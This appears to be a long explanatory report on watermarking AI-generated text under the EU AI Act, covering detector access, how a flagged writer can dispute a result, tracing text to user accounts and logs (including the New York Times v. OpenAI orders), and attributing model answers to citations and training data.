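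In *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, Bergmann (2026) reports that many users feared a watermark would expose and discredit anyone who had used Claude. Critics called it a scarlet letter, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. The chief executive of the AI company Writer claimed that the watermark treated everything Claude wrote as Anthropic's property. Bergmann rejects both charges because readers can't see the watermark and Anthropic claims no ownership. Bergmann adds that Google had used the same technology on Gemini's text since 2024 with almost no controversy. Bergmann writes for IBM, which had signed the EU's Code, but the comparison is fair and suggests that people were reacting more to the announcement than to any effect they had noticed.

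Anthropic replied on 14 August. It said the watermark had no practical effect on quality and readers couldn't notice it. It also said the watermark added no hidden characters and used no extra tokens, so customers would not pay more, and that nothing in the watermark or its key could identify a person, an organisation or a chat. Anthropic supported the claim about quality by citing Google's experiments and its own internal tests of Claude, but gave no figures for the internal tests.

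Kalina Bontcheva and Dino Pedreschi, two academics who had co-chaired the drafting of the Code, also defended watermarking. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a news report in which Bontcheva said that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the Code exempts. Both know the field well, but only Anthropic could compare Claude's writing with and without the watermark.

### What OpenAI and Google allow

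OpenAI took a narrower approach in October. By default, it watermarks only eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, for users in the European Union. API customers in any country can opt in for certain models. Rijo quotes the company as wanting "room to learn from real-world use and feedback" and notes that its documents don't list the models or the criteria for eligible text.

This approach affects fewer people than Anthropic's, but it makes a negative result harder to interpret. If an editor in Madrid and an editor in Chicago ask ChatGPT for the same profile, perhaps only the editor in Madrid will get watermarked text. Anyone testing the published profile would need to know where the editor was working, and readers usually don't know that.

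OpenAI's text detector is open only to researchers and expert organisations that apply, and the company decides case by case. It reports whether it found an OpenAI watermark, but doesn't reveal the user, the prompt or the conversation. By contrast, anyone can use OpenAI's web page for checking images.

Google has published the most about its method, including working code for a detector. But the detector needs the key used to watermark the text, so a researcher who downloads the code can test text from a model she has watermarked herself, but not an article that somebody wrote with Gemini. Nemecek and colleagues reported in September that no public tool could test for either Gemini's watermark or Claude's.

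### Three kinds of claim

Nemecek and colleagues sort the disputed claims by what it would take to settle them. The public can already test some, others need the provider's cooperation, and the rest need auditing bodies that do not exist yet.

Anyone can check whether a provider adds hidden characters. A user can copy an answer from Claude and have a short program list every character in it, including invisible ones. Suspicion about hidden characters had some basis, because in 2025 people found them in ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI described as a by-product of training. Inspections of Claude's text have so far supported Anthropic's claim that it adds none. Nemecek and colleagues point out that this was the only claim outsiders could test on the deployed system.

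Outside researchers can't check on their own whether the watermark makes Claude's answers worse. They would need answers to the same prompts from the same model with the watermark on and off, and only Anthropic can produce these because it doesn't let users turn the watermark off. Google made this comparison in an experiment on Gemini users, but it published only totals, which nobody outside the company could check.

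Whether a watermark identifies users depends on how the provider assigns its keys. The published SynthID-Text method puts no information about the user into the text. But a provider could give each customer a different key, then find out who had requested a text by checking which key matched. The text would contain nothing extra and would look the same to a reader. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no outside experiment could tell this arrangement from one with a single shared key. Anthropic denies that its watermark identifies users, but neither it nor its critics can prove who is right.

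A fixed watermark key makes particular words more likely when a model answers the same question repeatedly. Two customers could compare their answers and, if the favoured words differed, might suspect that they had different keys. But several keys would not prove that the provider was identifying anyone. Mistral's watermark, for example, picks one of several hidden sets of keys at random for each request, only to keep the answers varied. Matching results from two accounts would also not show whether a third had the same key. To rule out tracing of customers, somebody would have to inspect the provider's key records.

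### The published method and the system in use

Much of the August dispute confused the watermarking method with the deployed system. Users who said watermarking damages code could cite a real experiment, but it used a method that changes the model's probabilities, like the green lists described earlier. Anthropic says its method doesn't do this. In its defence, Anthropic cited Google's results for Gemini, a different model with its own settings.

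Anthropic describes its watermark as "a version of" SynthID-Text, which doesn't specify the settings or the number of tournament rounds. A provider can also set an entropy cutoff, which turns the watermark off whenever the model has too little choice of next token, but no provider discloses whether it uses one. Anthropic says that no watermark applies after "2 + 2 =", but this would be true with or without a cutoff, because a tournament has no effect when every competitor is the same token. A high cutoff could leave much of a factual article, such as the profile of Reyes, unmarked.

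Detection also depends on the software that runs the model. To save time, a provider can use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, tested SynthID-Text on the same open model with and without speculative decoding. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, speculative decoding lowered detection in 200-token answers from 89% to 50%. The researchers work at Meta and were introducing a competing watermark. They also chose how to combine SynthID-Text with speculative decoding, so another combination might lower detection less. But both tests used the same watermarking method, so an outsider who knows only that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text can't predict how often its detector will succeed.

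Mistral had a computer check the proofs of its watermark's guarantees, so the proofs are about as certain as mathematics can be. They show that the method doesn't distort each token's probabilities when the software follows it, but they don't show whether Mistral's servers run that software or who has access to the keys.

### Disputing a flag

Suppose a school runs Claude's detector on an essay, it reports a watermark, and the student says she wrote the essay herself. The school can't repeat the test with anyone else's detector because only Anthropic has the key. Anthropic also sets the score that counts as a watermark and runs the software. Nemecek and colleagues observe that the student can challenge the finding only with the tools of the company that produced it.

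She would want to know her score, above all. Detectors calculate one, but companies may report only the verdict, as OpenAI does. Take a detector that finds 80% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of others, and assume again that scores follow a bell curve with a constant spread. Its threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. If *z* is the score in those units, it multiplies the odds of a watermark by

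exp(3.17*z* − 5.02)

where 3.17 is the average score of a marked text. A score of 2.4, just over the threshold, multiplies the odds by about 13. A score of 4 multiplies them by about 2,100. If one essay in 100 at her school carries a watermark, the chance that hers does is about 12% with the lower score and 96% with the higher one. The verdict would be the same in both cases, so a student with a good defence might never learn that she had it.

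She would also want to know how the detector performs on essays like hers, including those by second-language writers. No company has published error rates that detailed for its deployed detector.

CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, imagines a recruiter who discounts a cover letter because of a watermark, and a publisher who doubts that an author wrote a manuscript. A student accused of using AI at least knows about the accusation, but the job applicant may just get a rejection and have no reason to ask about a detector.

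### Five remedies

Among five changes, Nemecek and colleagues propose that providers release matched outputs, with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports its score and threshold. Producing the outputs would take little more than changing a setting. Researchers could then measure how the watermark affects Claude itself and how often the detector flags human writing that Claude has only polished. For a fair test, researchers should choose the prompts, because a provider could otherwise pick subjects on which its watermark does well.

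Nemecek and colleagues also ask each provider to disclose its settings, including the strength of the watermark, any entropy cutoff, and the share of each kind of text that falls below that cutoff. They argue that this would not help people remove the watermark, because the attacks that already work don't use such information. The public would still have to trust that the provider had described its system correctly, although matched outputs would expose some false descriptions.

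Independent auditors could check things that released text cannot show, such as how many keys exist, who holds them and whether customers have separate ones. Auditors already examine key management in other security-critical fields, but no organisation accredits anyone to do it for watermarks. Audits would need to be repeated, since a company could reassign its keys afterwards. As part of the same reform, Nemecek and colleagues want published error rates and a way to dispute a flag without relying solely on the provider. The dispute process would help the student most, because an appeals body with access to the detector could retest her essay, see the score and explain how strong the evidence is.

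All of this evidence would be easier to use with a shared test protocol. Meta, Mistral and OpenAI have each compared watermarks under conditions they chose, and a watermark that passes one company's test might fail another's. A protocol would set the text lengths, the false-positive rate and the kinds of editing, and require separate results for each language and type of content. The AI Act lets the European Commission impose common rules if it finds a code of practice inadequate, but the Commission has judged the present Code adequate, so it seems unable to use that power for now.

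The last proposal is a common interface that would let anyone with access submit a text once and get a score from every provider's detector. Providers would not have to share their keys or methods. The interface would help most with text that has passed through several models, such as a draft written by one company's model and translated by another's. This proposal may also be the first put into practice, since the Code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by February 2027.

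### Should everyone be able to run the detector?

These remedies don't strictly require a public detector, and providers have reasons for not offering one. OpenAI cites "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Researchers add that someone with a detector could keep changing a text until the detector no longer flagged it.

In a survey of ChatGPT users that OpenAI ran in April 2023, 69% believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Willison (2024). Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to release one. Another survey that month found that people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one.

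Restricting access to the detector keeps it from a recruiter who would reject every flagged cover letter. But Anthropic gives access to educational organisations and not to students, and many of the accusations happen in schools. If the restriction is meant to prevent false accusations, a provider should at least let accused people obtain a second test.

Missed watermarks are a better reason for caution, because many people would wrongly take a negative result as proof that a person wrote the text. Still, companies accept this risk for pictures. In August, Indicator tested 13 companies' tools for detecting AI images and video and found that they needed work, but the companies offered them anyway. A public text detector could reject passages that are too short and show how often it misses watermarks. But some people would ignore the warning, and text loses its watermark more easily than a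 picture does.

As for evasion, Milis and colleagues found that a public detector adds a real but limited risk, mainly by helping forgers if it reports scores. This is a reason not to release scores to everyone, as Nemecek and colleagues want. It is not an argument against their other suggestion, giving scores to accredited testers, or against a single retest for an accused student, since one score would help a forger very little.

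Meta's TextSeal2 builds on the compromise of publishing one of two keys. It can merge any number of keys into one, so a provider could give each approved organisation a separate key. Adding keys weakens each organisation's test but not the provider's full test. With four keys, the correlation between any one of them and the choice of words is half what it would be with a single key.

Wider checking might also lead some people to switch to other models. The Australian Computer Society quotes analysts who warn that staff may turn to AI tools their employers have not approved. It also quotes a researcher who doubts that watermarks will change ordinary use at this stage. Willison argued in 2024 that determined cheats would use a provider that doesn't watermark its output. That argument is weaker now that the EU's rules cover every provider in its market, although they don't apply to someone who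 switches off the watermark in a model run at home.

### When the December deadline passed

The extra time for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. By then, Anthropic had extended its text watermark to older models as well as new releases. In early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including the older Claude Opus 3.

Far fewer people could look for the watermark. Anthropic's text detector was in "private preview" for the kinds of organisation the Code lists, such as regulators, media and schools. Selected businesses that had to check their own Claude output could also use it. Everyone else could fill in a form to register interest. Anthropic offered a free public tool for Content Credentials, but it works only on files. Mistral published a detailed account of its watermark and detector on the day of the deadline. Researchers can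 use it to study the method, but nobody can test an article for the watermark without Mistral's keys.

*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, whose 2022 proposal led to several of these watermarks, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public lacked effective detection tools. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency", meaning that a detector can read the disclosure but the person looking at the content can't.

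The criticism concerns policy more than compliance, since the Code lets providers restrict text detectors while the results remain unreliable.

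## Can a text be traced to the person who asked for it?

The watermarks described so far link a text to a model, which may have many users. OpenAI's models have over a billion a week, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. Reyes doesn't need to know who asked for the profile as long as she knows who published it. If it had appeared on an anonymous blog, she would have nobody to sue until she found out who was behind it. The provider could help by building the customer's identity into the watermark or by searching its records of what the model wrote.

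### An account number in the choice of words

A multi-bit watermark carries a short message made of zeros and ones, such as an account number, a time or a model version. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages, so 20 bits can distinguish 1,048,576 accounts and 30 bits about 1.07 billion.

*Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the green-list method to carry such a message. To encode the six bits 110111, for example, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to shuffle the vocabulary before each new token and divide it into six equal parts, one for each bit. Most of the bits are 1, so the software favours the five parts that stand for a 1 over the third, which stands for the 0. Someone with the key can recreate the parts and count how many tokens of the finished text fall into each. The third part will have unusually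 few, which reveals the 0.

A longer message leaves less evidence for each bit. With 20 bits, each part of the vocabulary would supply an average of only 10 tokens in a 200-token profile. If half the bits were ones and the mark was strong enough to make 80% of the tokens green, the favoured parts would average 16 tokens and the others 4. Chance will sometimes blur that difference. Even if the decoder reads each bit correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the probability that it gets all 20 right is

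0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

The provider can strengthen the signal by favouring a smaller share of the vocabulary, but the model then has fewer suitable words to choose from. As Xu and colleagues enlarged the favoured share in tests of an earlier 64-bit method on Meta's Llama 2, the text improved but the decoder recovered fewer bits.

*PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hides a message in the choice of words without changing the model's probabilities. If the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, "overcast" covers the first 0.6 of a line from 0 to 1 and "grey" covers the rest. A key is used to generate a random-looking point on the line, and the software writes the word that covers it. To send a 1 instead of a 0, a simplified version of the method first moves the point half the length of the line, continuing from the start if it passes the end. If the point is at 0.3, a 0 produces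 "overcast", while a 1 moves the point to 0.8 and produces "grey". If the point is at 0.05, a 1 moves it only to 0.55, so both produce "overcast" and the word doesn't show which was sent. The decoder combines this partial evidence across the whole text. Decoding depends on how much of the line each word covered, so it requires the original model or a similar one.

In tests on open models, the method recovered a complete 36-bit message from 91.7% of 200-token texts, more than three times the rate of the best earlier method that left the probabilities unchanged. This is higher than the 80% OpenAI reported for an easier yes-or-no test at the same length, but the open models probably had more freedom in choosing words than a leading commercial model would, and OpenAI limits how much randomness textGrain uses.

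For tracing a text to an account, the share of messages recovered in full matters more than the share of correct bits, because one wrong bit changes the account number. Leaving most numbers unassigned gives some protection against naming the wrong customer. Thirty-six bits allow about 69 billion numbers, so if a provider assigned a billion of them to accounts at random, a misread number would belong to a real customer only about 1.5% of the time. With 30 bits, it nearly always would. Editing the text adds errors, and if it reduced the accuracy of each bit to 95%, the decoder would recover all 36 bits from only about 16% of texts.

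### A separate key for each customer

If each customer has a different watermark key, the text needs no hidden message, but the provider has to test it against every key. At a false-positive rate of 1%, comparing an unmarked text with a million keys would produce about 10,000 false matches. To keep the chance of any false match to about 1%, the provider would have to set the false-positive rate for each key at one in 100 million.

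A detector that finds 80% of marked 200-token texts at a 1% false-positive rate would find fewer than 1% of them at a false-positive rate of one in 100 million, again assuming that its scores follow a bell curve with a constant spread. To find 80% at the stricter rate, it would need texts of about 830 tokens.

Separate keys work better when there are few suspects. With ten possible customers, the same detector could identify the right one from 200 tokens about half the time while keeping the overall risk of a false match near 1%. Xu and colleagues point out that some multi-bit schemes have a similar problem with large numbers, because their decoders have to try every possible message.

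Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their systems do not identify users. OpenAI's assurance, as Rijo reports it, covers only what its detector reveals, and a mark can contain information that the detector doesn't reveal. Outsiders can't confirm either assurance, and neither covers the provider's logs.

### What the provider has kept

A provider can also search its stored answers for the disputed words to find which account received them. It might do this because it suspects misuse or because a court orders it to. Whether the search finds anything depends on which service the customer used and how long ago. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) gives the company's usual retention rules at the time and the services affected by a court order to preserve logs.

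| Service | Usual retention | Did the preservation order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | OpenAI removes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user decides; OpenAI removes deleted or unsaved chats within 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide; OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days | No |
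| Standard API | OpenAI removes prompts and answers from its logs after 30 days | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never logs prompts or answers | No |

If the editor used a personal ChatGPT account and never deleted the chat, a record might still exist years later. If the news company had built its own writing tool on the zero-retention service, OpenAI would never have kept a record, and Reyes would have to ask the news company for its own records.

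### The ChatGPT logs in the *New York Times* case

The fullest example of a court dealing with such records is a copyright dispute. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems. The case is now one of a group of 16 suits, according to the National Law Review (2026). The news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how the system used their work.

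Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* recounts that in May 2025 the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI appealed, arguing that this broke its privacy commitments. The two sides later agreed to end the duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025. Under the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI still has to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

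One term of that agreement comes close to what Reyes would need. The news organisations listed nearly 90 web domains, many of them belonging to news sites. OpenAI searched for accounts associated with those domains and agreed to keep preserving their logs, wherever the requests came from. The order does not explain how OpenAI matched accounts to domains, but email addresses are an obvious possibility. A publisher's web address can therefore lead to an account even when the text has no watermark, though the search might miss an editor who signed up with a personal address.

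A separate dispute concerned how many of the stored logs OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI says the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce 20 million with identifying details removed, and in December she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs and produce only those. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's rejection of that offer on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

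Wang had reasoned that even chats unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she found that users were adequately protected because the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order restricted its use. OpenAI says it has complied, under controls meant to stop the *Times* from copying or printing irrelevant chats.

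On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. These logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. In July the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They alleged that it had deleted logs and had concealed for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" in Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). As of 2 November, the judge had not decided whether either side could win without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

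These orders show that a court can make a provider preserve and produce enormous numbers of logs. But the plaintiffs wanted to know what ChatGPT had written, and the logs they received were supposed to hide who had asked for it. Such a sample would be almost useless to Reyes. If OpenAI had drawn it from 20 billion logs, it would have a one in 1,000 chance of including the editor's chat. The de-identification might also have masked both her name and the editor's.

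Reyes would need a single conversation with the account details attached. That would intrude on far fewer people, but it would fully expose the one person it concerned. Wang's reasoning gives only limited guidance here, because she relied partly on de-identification. The fight over search tools would also matter to Reyes, because she would have no easy way to check a provider's claim that it could not search its logs for her name.

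### From an account to a person

Suppose the provider finds that its model wrote the sentence about Reyes for a particular account. Three editors may share that login. The time of the request and the newsroom's shift records might identify which one made the request, but someone outside the company could have made it with a stolen password.

The account holder may also be an intermediary. Customers can reach Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, and other companies sell their users products built on these models. If the provider gives each customer a separate key, that key might identify only a software company with thousands of subscribers. Reyes would have to ask that company for its logs too, and it might not have kept any.

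If an automated agent requested the profile, perhaps no person asked for it. A program could collect the names of local contractors every night and request an article about each one. The account would identify whoever set up or paid for the program, and that person may never have heard of Reyes.

According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*, Anthropic said in April that it was working on an age check that would ask some users for a government ID and a live selfie. Such a check can link an account to a real person more reliably than an email address can, but it doesn't show who used the account to request a particular text.

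An account match also does not show who published the text or who made it defamatory. Anthropic warns that people may modify marked content, take excerpts from it or combine it with other material. If an editor emailed a harmless draft to a colleague and the colleague added the fraud conviction, an account number in the surrounding words would still point to the editor. Someone could frame a colleague by building a malicious post around text from the colleague's account. If the provider still has the log, a court can compare the original answer with the published text.

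### Misuse, privacy and anonymous speech

Tracing text to customers has some serious uses. Xu and colleagues want to trace fake news, phishing emails and fraudulent reviews, and Guo and colleagues mention employees who misuse a company's private model. A multi-bit mark could show that hundreds of reviews on different websites came from one account, even if the provider had deleted its logs.

The drawback of marking text with an account number is that the mark would last as long as the text. Even if a user deleted her chat, she couldn't remove the mark from copies that other people had made. If a civil servant asked a model to tidy up a complaint about her department, then published it anonymously, the complaint would carry her account number, and her government could demand that the provider decode it. The key holder could also run the decoder over every comment on a political forum, without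 suspecting anyone in particular.

Law enforcement agencies are already among the groups eligible to use Anthropic's detector. If Claude's watermark carried an account number, they could use the detector to identify anonymous writers, unless Anthropic withheld the number.

Logs also create privacy risks. They contain prompts, which may reveal much more than the published text, and a provider can search them in bulk. OpenAI had an obvious interest in keeping possible evidence from its opponents, but it was right that most of the people in the 20 million chats had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Removing names doesn't entirely protect them, since people often describe their work, health or family in enough detail to be recognised.

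For Reyes, a court-ordered search for one passage seems preferable to a mark that identifies every customer. A judge could require her to show a plausible claim before the provider named anyone, and could limit the search to the disputed words. The search would fail if the provider no longer had the log, and some services keep logs for only 30 days. Universal account marks would fill that gap, but they would make every user traceable, and anyone determined to stay hidden could still rewrite the text or run a model at home.

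The case for identifying marks is stronger inside a single organisation. An employer that runs a private model can tell its staff about the mark, and may already have good reason to record who used the system. A public provider could instead use the same bits to encode the model's version, which would not identify any user.

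## Can an answer be traced to its sources and training data?

The fraud conviction in the profile of Reyes may have come from a web page about another Anna Reyes or from something similar in the training data, or the model may have made it up. Knowing who requested the profile would not show which of these happened. People use "attribution" for three ways of investigating this. A displayed citation is a link that the system puts beside a statement. A training-data match shows that a document the model learned from contains the same words as the answer. An influence estimate predicts how the answer would have changed if a document had been missing from the training data.

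The source an answer cites, the text it matches, and the training data the model learned it from can all be different. For example, a system could cite a court's website for a sentence that matches a blog post word for word, even though the model learned the fact mainly from an encyclopedia.

### How a system cites a web page

*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's parameters do not link back to its training data. A model that answers from training alone generates references the same way it generates any other text, so it may cite a page that doesn't exist.

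Retrieval-augmented generation gives the system real pages to cite. The software searches the web, fetches pages and adds passages from them to the model's prompt. According to Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI*, Claude's software divides this material into chunks, each with its own ID. The model writes the IDs of chunks that support its claims, and the software turns them into links.

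Search-enabled models cite their sources inconsistently. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI Disclosures Project, examined 13,929 answers from March and April 2025 by search-enabled versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar. By the study's counts, 29.9% of the answers had no citation, although Creative Commons gives the figure as "more than 30%". Gemini produced over half of the uncited answers because 92% of its answers had no citation, compared with 25% for GPT-4o and 11% for Sonar.

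Some of the uncited answers may have had no web source to credit. In 15.6% of all answers, the log showed no page visits. Strauss and colleagues counted only citations to logged pages, so these answers all counted as uncited. In the remaining uncited answers, about 14% of all answers, the system retrieved at least one page but cited none. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI's logs seemed to omit some pages that its models had used.

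A more recent audit found fewer uncited answers. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, collected 1,140 answers to mental health questions in June and July 2026 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview. Overall, 7.3% of answers had no citation, with rates of 14.5% for ChatGPT, 7.1% for Google and 0.3% for Perplexity. ChatGPT cited nothing in a third of its answers in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana. The improvement may be partly due to the questions, since the 2025 sample also included requests for stories, which call for a source less obviously than "How is PTSD diagnosed?" does.

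An answer can link to a source without naming it in the text, so readers may not know whose work they are reading. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) gave models from four companies web search and asked them about 140 Canadian news articles. The answers linked to a Canadian news site 52% of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time. When the researchers asked for sources, the share that named one rose to between 74% and 97%, depending on the model. The companies could therefore make their systems name sources much more often.

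### Does the cited page support the claim?

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required web searches. A program paired each sentence in the resulting reports with its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

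More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages.

These percentages depend heavily on the scoring rules. The judge gave no credit when it was uncertain. The program also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so one link at the end of a paragraph could produce several failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions another benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It notes that such tests assume the links are real, and reports that 3–13% of links are fabricated.

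*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran controlled tests. Only 1–2% of the cited links were invented. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases, and other links in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims relied on pages that the system had retrieved but not cited.

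At least 15% of claims had no support in any retrieved page and may have come from the model's training. These claims were the least reliable. Their accuracy scores averaged 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 in ChatGPT for claims that the adjacent citation supported. A language model assigned these scores, so the ranking is probably more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

The uncited pages could matter most for Reyes. If the system found a report about another Anna Reyes and used it without a link, the editor could check every citation and still not see the page that caused the mistake. The provider's search log might be the only record that the system retrieved it.

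### Matching an answer with training documents

If the system didn't search the web, an investigator can look for the model's words in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. The tool works because the institute publishes all the training data for these models. For one model with 32 billion parameters, the data consist of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

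Reading all of this for every answer would take far too long, so the institute sorts it in advance. An index called a suffix array lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. All the passages that begin "convicted of fraud" are next to each other in the index, and a computer can find them much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace then works as follows:

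1. Starting from each token of the answer, it finds the longest run of text that also appears word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the runs that are long or contain rare words. For a 200-token profile, it would keep at most ten.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the prompt and the answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of some 450 tokens.

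A match shows where the model could have learned a phrase. Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the matching document as the cause of the answer or as evidence for it. The phrase "convicted of fraud in 2019" might match reports about dozens of people, none of them named Reyes.

OLMoTrace can also miss the real source because it finds only exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code after changing the names of variables and functions. Each new name interrupted the match, and in snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. Similarly, if the model had learned from a report that "the judge found Reyes guilty of cheating clients" and then wrote that a court convicted her of fraud, OLMoTrace would have almost no shared wording to match.

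### Estimating which documents caused an answer

The most direct way to find out whether a document caused an answer would be to train the model again without it and compare the results. Doing this for every document is impossible, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. Suppose a model learned from *n* documents. The influence of a document *z* on an answer *y* is roughly

(1/n) · g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

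Here g(y) is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how a small change in that parameter would affect the logarithm of the answer's probability. g(z) is the same list for the document. If the two lists are similar, the changes that helped the model learn *z* also made *y* more likely. *H* is a matrix that describes how the parameters interact, and its inverse, H⁻¹, adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains them. The result estimates how far the logarithm of the answer's probability would fall without the document. A result of 0.7 means removing the document would roughly halve the probability.

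The matrix makes this hard to compute because it has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that is about 10²¹ entries, which would take about two billion terabytes to store at two bytes each. Researchers at Anthropic have experimented with using a simpler matrix, and another method, TRAK, treats the whole model as if it were linear. According to Creative Commons, the estimates can be fairly accurate for small models but quickly become unreliable for larger ones, and different methods often disagree.

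Even the exact formula is an approximation. It assumes that training has settled at a minimum and that removing a document would change the parameters only slightly. It also considers documents one at a time. If the training data contained 20 copies of a false report about Reyes, removing one might make almost no difference, so every copy could get a low score even though together they caused the error.

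These methods are also hard to test, because nobody knows for certain which documents a large model learned a fact from. *TRAK* (2023) uses a benchmark in which researchers train an existing model further on a set of abstracts, identify the facts it gets right only after that training, and check whether the method finds the abstracts that state those facts. This is a sensible test, but an abstract can state a fact without being the one the model learned it from.

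A document's effect on an answer is easier to study when the system retrieved the document for that answer. Researchers can remove the document from the prompt, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. A method called ContextCite removes random subsets of the sources to reduce the number of runs.

### What can an outsider do with a closed model?

| Kind of attribution | What an outsider can do | What only the provider can do |
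|---|---|---|
| Displayed citation | Open the page and check whether it supports the claim | See which other pages the system retrieved |
| Training-data match | Test whether the model recites a text that the outsider already has | Search the whole training set |
| Influence estimate | Remove a document that the outsider put in the prompt and run the model again | Estimate the effect of training documents, which requires the parameters and the data |

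Outsiders can sometimes infer what kind of material a company used to train a model. In a second experiment, Bridgman and Owen turned web search off and asked the models about 2,267 Canadian news stories. For stories from before a model's training data ended, 74% of answers showed at least some knowledge of the event. For later stories, only about one answer in ten was accurate. The drop is good evidence that the knowledge came from training, but the experiment can't identify which newspaper supplied a fact, because news agencies and Wikipedia cover the same events. Of the answers that showed knowledge, 92% included no attribution.

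### The song lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI*

A court has accepted a model's output as evidence of what the model contains. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) reports that GEMA used very simple prompts to get ChatGPT to produce complete lyrics, including those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The Munich Regional Court largely ruled in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025.

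A Munich court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised song lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that an investigator can demonstrate memorisation by showing that a model repeatedly gives the same or a very similar response to simple prompts with web search turned off. Otherwise, the model could copy the lyrics from a web page. The court did not need to decide how the models stored the words.

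OpenAI argued that ChatGPT doesn't store specific texts and generates its output from probabilities. The court replied that a model could not reproduce long and complex lyrics by coincidence, as RTTNews' *German court rules against OpenAI for using song lyrics without license* reports. Coincidence is indeed very unlikely. If a model that had never seen a song could guess each next word correctly half the time, it would get 100 words in a row right about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

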